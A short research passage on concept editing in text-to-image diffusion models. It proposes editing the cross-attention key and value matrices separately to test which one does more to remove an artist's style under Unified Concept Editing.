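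Lu and colleagues compare edits in different parts of the network, but Unified Concept Editing changes both W_K and W_V, so we can't tell from their results which of the two matters. We could edit each matrix separately and repeat the tests. If we edited only W_V, the image would still attend to the artist's name as before but receive the value for "art". Editing only W_K would change the attention pattern, but any part of the image that still attended to the name would receive the artist's original value. We therefore expect the W_V edit to remove more of the style.
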